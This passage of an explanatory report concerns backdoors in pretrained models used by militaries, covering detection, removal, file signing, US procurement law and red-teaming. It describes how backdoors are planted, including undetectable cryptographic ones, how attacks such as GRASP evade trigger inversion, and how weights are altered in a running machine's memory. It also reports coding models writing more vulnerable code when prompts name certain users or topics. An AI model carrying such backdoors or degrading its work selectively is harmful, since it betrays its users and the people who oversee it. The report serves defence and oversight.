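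Combining detectors from different teams helped, evidently because their programs made different mistakes. For the December 2020 round, the evaluators trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams. Its average loss was 0.148, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Similar classifiers using only one team's detectors had losses equivalent to probabilities of 69 to 79 per cent.

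Nearly all the test models had strong backdoors, because the programme rejected models in which the trigger did not work reliably. The evaluators later tested detectors on some of the rejected models. On question-answering models with weak backdoors, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC. Weak backdoors lowered scores much more on large language models. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 on models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models whose triggers all fell short of that rate, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

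Ordinary fine-tuning weakens most backdoors. A backdoor that works every time in the downloaded parent model might work in 20 per cent of cases after the army fine-tunes the model. It would still be dangerous but could be harder to find. The engineers should therefore inspect the parent on arrival, when an ordinary backdoor is strongest, as well as the fine-tuned model.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade a known detector. Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by following gradients towards a patch that works. One of the TrojAI teams built an attack, GRASP, that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that the gradients no longer lead there. The backdoor still worked, and trigger inversion failed to find it. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) does not test its detector in this way. The detector caught two evasive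 attacks, but neither was designed to evade it.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who trains a model for somebody else can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The paper gives two constructions, each for a different kind of inspector.

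The first can be added to any classifier and stays hidden from an inspector who can only send inputs and read the answers. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds this check to the model. If small details of the input contain a valid signature for the rest of it, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. An inspector without the secret key can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most of modern cryptography.

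An inspector who can read the whole model might notice the signature check, so the second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training sets only the layer after it. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that conceals a secret direction, and moving an input along that direction changes the model's answer. To tell the altered weights from normal ones, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible and that is related to the lattice problems behind some newer encryption schemes. The paper also gives a version for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

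The fixed first layer resembles a frozen feature extractor, but the second proof does not cover networks such as ResNet-50, whose features are learned from a million pictures. The first construction covers any classifier, but the signature has to match each input exactly. Paint seen through a drone's camera could hardly achieve that, so an attacker would have to alter the digital picture.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem rules out any efficient program that can certify every possible model as free of backdoors. Inspecting the army's parent model can still be useful, and TrojAI's high scores don't contradict the theorem, because the programme's models contained no backdoors of this kind. Reese and colleagues say work by Goldwasser and others provides evidence that removing a backdoor may be practical even where detecting it is not.

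### Pruning, retraining and distillation

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without being sure that the model has one. **Pruning** deletes neurons that seem to serve only the trigger. Engineers run clean pictures through the model, find neurons that hardly ever respond, and set their outputs to zero. The method needs neurons that respond only to the trigger, and Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network had such neurons. A version called fine-pruning then trains the remaining network on clean data to recover lost accuracy. An attacker can defeat pruning by making the backdoor use neurons that the model also needs for clean pictures.

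In TrojAI's image-repair round, one team used simple weight pruning as a baseline. After pruning, the triggers still worked in 24 per cent of cases. Accuracy on clean pictures was 71 per cent for the backdoored models but only 51 per cent for models that had never been backdoored. An army that pruned every downloaded model as a precaution could seriously degrade those without backdoors.

**Retraining** on clean data is the simplest remedy, but the refined backdoors in language models and robots can largely survive it. Stronger versions deliberately disrupt the model first. In selective amnesia, the engineers train the model on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrain it on the task with a small set of correct labels. They don't need to know the trigger. With the army's 2,000 pictures, though, the second stage may not restore everything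 the parent learned from a million.

If trigger inversion has produced a candidate trigger, engineers can target the backdoor more precisely through a form of unlearning. They paste the trigger onto pictures of tanks, keep the label "tank" and train the model on these pictures so that it learns to ignore the trigger. With triggers recovered from text models, one team reduced the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. The result depends on the search having found the real trigger or something close to it.

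**Distillation** trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first on clean inputs. Since these inputs don't contain the trigger, the student has less opportunity to learn the response to it. One method fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model to serve as the teacher, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns, using 5 per cent of the clean training data. An army could also distil with unlabelled drone footage, because the teacher's outputs replace the labels. But a student that starts from the suspect model's weights inherits the backdoor, which training then has to remove, and a student trained from scratch needs far more images.

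The best result in the image-repair round came from a program that does not change the model's weights. It compares the model's internal activations on a picture with those on 300 reference pictures, and corrects them before the model gives its answer. Triggers then worked in only 7 per cent of cases, and clean accuracy stayed at 96 per cent or more. The program was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, so like weight analysis it needs a collection of clean and backdoored models. In a related test, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18 to 29 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 97 to about 90 per cent.

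### Measuring a repair

Destroying a model also removes its backdoor, so a measure of repair has to include what the model can still do. TrojAI used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The first factor is the share of the backdoor that the repair removed, and the second is the share of ordinary accuracy that it preserved. Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.40 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85. Then

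fidelity = (0.55 / 0.95) × (0.85 / 0.90) = 0.579 × 0.944 = 0.55

A perfect repair scores 1. A repair scores 0 if it does nothing, or if it removes the backdoor but also all the model's accuracy. The score doesn't show which of the two factors is low. A fidelity of 0.55 could also mean that the repair removed the backdoor completely but also 45 per cent of the model's accuracy, which would be a very different problem for the army.

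For large language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52 over 21 models. This can't be compared with the similar figure in the worked case, because the leaderboard's average appears to include clean models, for which the programme sets the first factor to 1. The published MMLU averages fit a test set of 12 backdoored models and 9 clean ones. On such a set, a program that changed nothing would have scored 1 on the clean models and 0 on the backdoored ones, or 0.43 overall.

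Without the clean models, the best entry's fidelity comes to roughly 0.17. Its repaired models still gave the attacker's response in 66 per cent of triggered cases. Another entry reduced this to 41 per cent, but its models scored 25 per cent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

If an army suspects that its vehicle classifier has a backdoor, downloading a different parent model and fine-tuning it on the same 2,000 pictures is better than repairing the classifier, and takes hours. Repair would be most valuable for a large language model that an army has adapted at great expense and has few substitutes for, but TrojAI's repairs worked least well on large language models.

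## Provenance checks, file signatures and procurement rules

Engineers who replace a suspect parent model with another public one first need to confirm that the new file is the one its publisher released. They can establish this with near certainty, but they cannot be as sure whether the model contains a backdoor.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, which people normally write as 64 characters. ResNet-50's 25 million parameters take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each, and an ordinary computer can hash them in about a second. If somebody changes one bit of one weight, about half of the 256 bits change, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The attack on Qwen's memory component altered only 0.019 per cent of the parameters, but the altered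 file would have a different hash.

The engineers need a trustworthy copy of the original hash to compare with. An attacker who breaks into the publisher's account can replace both the model and the hash displayed beside it. Publishers can guard against this by digitally signing the hash, as long as they keep the secret key away from the download site. The attacker can still upload an altered model under a similar name and sign it with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the engineers have to check whose it is.

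A model usually comes as several files, including settings and sometimes program code. A signature on the weights alone would miss an attack hidden in the code. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Publishers choose whether to use such tools, so an army that insists on signatures may have fewer models to pick from.

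### From the publisher to the drone

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. In May 2026 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its G7 partners published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI systems, ExecutiveGov reports. The list covers models, datasets, computing infrastructure, security measures and performance figures, according to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*. CyberMaterial's *CISA Releases AI SBOM Guidance* explains that an ordinary software list is not enough because a buyer of AI also needs to know which model a system descends from and how it was fine-tuned.

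For the army's vehicle classifier, the bill would list the public ResNet-50 with its publisher and hash, the 2,000 pictures with their sources, and the version of the training software. The table covers the model from download to use.

| Stage | Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers download the parent | Publisher's signature | The publisher released exactly this file | The publisher's model contains a backdoor |
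| Engineers load the training pictures | Hash of the approved set | Nobody has changed the set since approval | The approved set includes poisoned pictures |
| Engineers finish fine-tuning | Army's own signature and bill of materials | Which parent, data and software the engineers recorded | The model has inherited a fault from one of them |
| Engineers compress the model for the drone | New signature, linked to the tested version | Which model the compressed file came from | Compression has changed the model's behaviour |
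| The drone starts | Signature check before loading | The stored file is the approved one | Somebody changes the weights in memory afterwards |

Fine-tuning a model produces a new file, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The bill of materials still records the parent model, but whoever fills it in, such as a contractor, could name the wrong parent by mistake or on purpose.

The bill of materials may prove most useful long after delivery. If a publisher discovers that somebody poisoned a model's training data, an army with good records can find every classifier built on that model the same day. Without those records, the army would have to ask each unit what it had downloaded.

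### Changing the weights in a running machine

In October 2026 the hardware security company Eclypsium demonstrated the type of attack in the last row of the table by altering a model's weights in the memory of a running computer built on Nvidia's platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, its researchers greatly increased the probability one model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack does not change the stored file, so hash and signature checks still pass.

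The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches either the data processing unit, a chip that helps run a data centre, or the baseboard management controller, a small computer that staff use to manage a server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. An attacker with access to the data processing unit can then read the machine's memory and change it in less than a minute.

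Nvidia responded that it had "reviewed the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know about, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says they work only if operators configure them properly. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible, though one saw no fundamental difference from older attacks that write directly to memory. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that monitors such hardware.

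The route is realistic even if the idea is old. Nvidia's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used package of management-controller software. Attackers can also damage weights by inducing memory errors. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes 2025 research in which such errors on an Nvidia graphics card cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A single bit can matter that much because, in a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Users would soon notice such a large loss of accuracy, whereas Eclypsium changed particular answers.

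An AI assistant for army staff that runs on a shared server is more exposed to this attack than a classifier on a small drone, which would not normally contain either component. Engineers can periodically hash the weights in memory, but an attacker who can rewrite the memory may be able to alter the checking program too. Protection therefore has to come from the hardware settings, which the model's bill of materials may not describe in enough detail.

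### What American law and policy require

The main American provisions are in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to set a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks and serialisation attacks, in which a model file carries code that runs when somebody opens it. Congress also required a report by 31 August 2026 on the department's practices, including the risks of models from companies in foreign countries of concern.

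In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a security framework for the AI that the Defense Department acquires. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering and theft, and it covers a system's weights, source code, development data and evaluation software. The Secretary must then write the requirements into the department's contract rules, or take similar action, and weigh them against any slowdown in AI development. Until that happens, the section imposes no security duties on contractors.

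Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for contractors. In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro calls the provision an important first. However, AFACPO's *Class Deviation 2026-O0025, Revision 2* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the department sent contracting officers instructions on suspending the second phase of CMMC, so the new AI requirements may have to start from a scheme that is partly on hold. Another provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, sets up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models.

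The department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, has issued its own binding instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). It took effect on 8 September 2026 and exempts early research until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. It tells teams to consider existing and open-source software before developing their own, which may bring in more outside models. Teams must assess third-party components for trustworthiness, integrity protections and possible foreign influence, and list them all in a bill of materials, according to ExecutiveGov.

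MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes a further requirement to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This clearly covers a coding assistant. The rule on third-party components is a better fit for a public ResNet-50 inside a vehicle classifier, because the model is part of the product rather than a tool for making it.

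Other measures leave more to judgement. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) told its chief information officer to check, as far as possible, that China, Russia and other adversaries cannot use suppliers to compromise the department's information technology. The department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) matches known attacks on AI to security controls. Teams choose the controls that suit their system, but every system still needs formal authorisation before use.

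In June 2026 President Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers and test it for security. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* reports that contracts must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system. Such a clause restrains a supplier that hosts or updates a model, but not a stranger who altered a public model before the army or its contractor downloaded it.

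More explicit rules may follow. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026 mentions compromises of the supply chain used to fine-tune a model. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft of the next defence act, proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Guidance from security agencies and allies

The 2025 guidance on AI data security from CISA and its partners advises organisations to verify the source of data as they collect it and to check its quality, according to ExecutiveGov. Separate international guidance on AI supply chains, which TechInformed dates to October 2025 with an update in March 2026, warns specifically about pretrained models and third-party datasets. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes advice to monitor vendors over time and to write security requirements and audit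 rights into contracts. An army can set such terms with a company, but it usually has no contract with the publisher of a free model.

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that binds the ministry's own organisations. NATO's members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including traceability and reliability. Both are government commitments, not contract terms that suppliers sign.

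The American and allied measures differ in whom they bind and how directly they deal with a reused model.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Treatment of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Congress, section 1512 | The department | Covers tampering and supply chains without naming pretrained models |
| U.S. Congress, section 1513 | The department, and contractors once the contract rules change | Covers weights and development data without naming pretrained models |
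| Department of War, software instruction | The department's organisations | Requires checks on third-party components and a record of some models |
| CISA and partners, data security | Nobody | Concerns data used to develop, test and operate AI |
| International supply chain guidance | Nobody | Names pretrained models as a source of risk |
| CISA and G7, bill of materials | Nobody | Asks for details of models and datasets |

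The most direct warning about pretrained models therefore appears in advice that armies don't have to follow. The binding American provisions are broad enough to cover these models, but much depends on how officials write the detailed requirements.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

Congress has also restricted models based on who developed them. Section 1532 of the *FY2026 NDAA* bans AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or by High Flyer and firms tied to it, from the department's systems and from work on its contracts. For other developers based in China or certain other countries, the Secretary only has to consider a ban. The Secretary can waive the prohibition for research, testing, military operations and critical missions.

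Freshfields, a law firm, compares the ban to the earlier one on Huawei equipment and notes that contractors have to investigate a model's origins and ownership. Transfer learning complicates this because the act covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any successor, but does not specify whether that includes a model that an American company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. A bill of materials would at least show that the model came from those weights.

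The best argument for a ban is that if engineers can't prove a model is free of backdoors, they have to rely partly on trust in its maker, and a company under an adversary's jurisdiction is hard to trust. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report from the large American defence contractor Booz Allen, recommends that the government block Chinese models by default. It also argues from cost, since the United States let cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment into its telephone networks and later faced a bill of billions of dollars to replace it.

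Booz Allen based this recommendation on tests of four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. It asked them to write, check or modify software and varied the description of the user. In one comparison, each model built an administration console, first for an unspecified user and then for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent when the prompt mentioned the agency. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 5 per cent and the other by 20. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent.

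An earlier study, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), similarly found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If the effect is real, it matters to an army whatever its cause, because engineers who tested a coding assistant without mentioning those topics would not see it.

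Neither result shows that somebody planted a backdoor. Booz Allen states that the models did not insert backdoors in the code and that it has no proof anyone intended the flaws. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 3,389 test runs, but after refusals the team could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the user, that would be fewer than eight per combination, though the team repeated key tests up to 15 times. With so few runs, a rise of 5 per cent could easily be chance. One American model also cannot represent all the others.

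The appendix reports that the Chinese models refused tasks directed against China "in all cases" while accepting the same tasks directed against Russia, but all the average refusal rates in its chart are below 100 per cent. A refusal is visible, so it may delay a project but can't hide a flaw in it.

Critics of a ban by nationality can use the same data, because the developer's country did not reliably predict how secure the code was. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, below the American model's. Qwen3-Coder did worst, but its maker, Alibaba, is not among the companies that section 1532 bans automatically.

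A developer's nationality is an even weaker guide to attacks through transfer learning. An American publisher can unknowingly train on poisoned web pages, and anybody can alter an American model and upload the result. A rule against Chinese developers would prevent neither of these attacks. It makes sense for an army to exclude a developer that an enemy government could pressure, especially when a comparable model is available elsewhere, but the replacement needs the same signature checks, inspection and testing as a Chinese model would. Booz Allen itself admits that American companies offer too few cheap alternatives, so the cost of a ban will vary from project to project.

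### Testing and red-teaming for the US Air Force

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report to the US Air Force, gives the most complete advice on testing. It describes ordinary cyber intrusion as the most likely way to attack a military AI system, so it puts strong cyber defence first. It also warns that open-source components and data may contain an adversary's contributions, even when developers adapt them for a mission.

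The committee recommends a well-resourced red team during development to look for weaknesses that ordinary performance tests would miss. Developers should then train the system against the attacks the team finds and build detectors for them, and the Air Force's testers should work closely with the developers to check whether these defences work. A January 2023 Pentagon directive already has operational testers evaluate autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action". President Trump's memorandum ordered an update of that directive within 90 days.

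The committee accepts that nobody can test every possible trigger, so it suggests planting a simulated backdoor and checking whether the system's monitor detects it. The army's engineers could do this with a copy of their classifier and a shape painted on a training vehicle. They should plant the backdoor in the parent model before fine-tuning, since that is the most important route of attack here. It isn't clear whether SABER, DARPA's programme of field tests, will test this route.

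The committee proposes such monitors for attacks that degrade a system's overall performance, but a selective backdoor would barely change that performance. If the army's drones take 10,000 pictures a day and a trigger makes the classifier mislabel tanks in 10 of them, its accuracy drops from 92 to 91.9 per cent. The monitor could not measure that drop directly, because nobody knows the correct labels until an analyst looks at the pictures.
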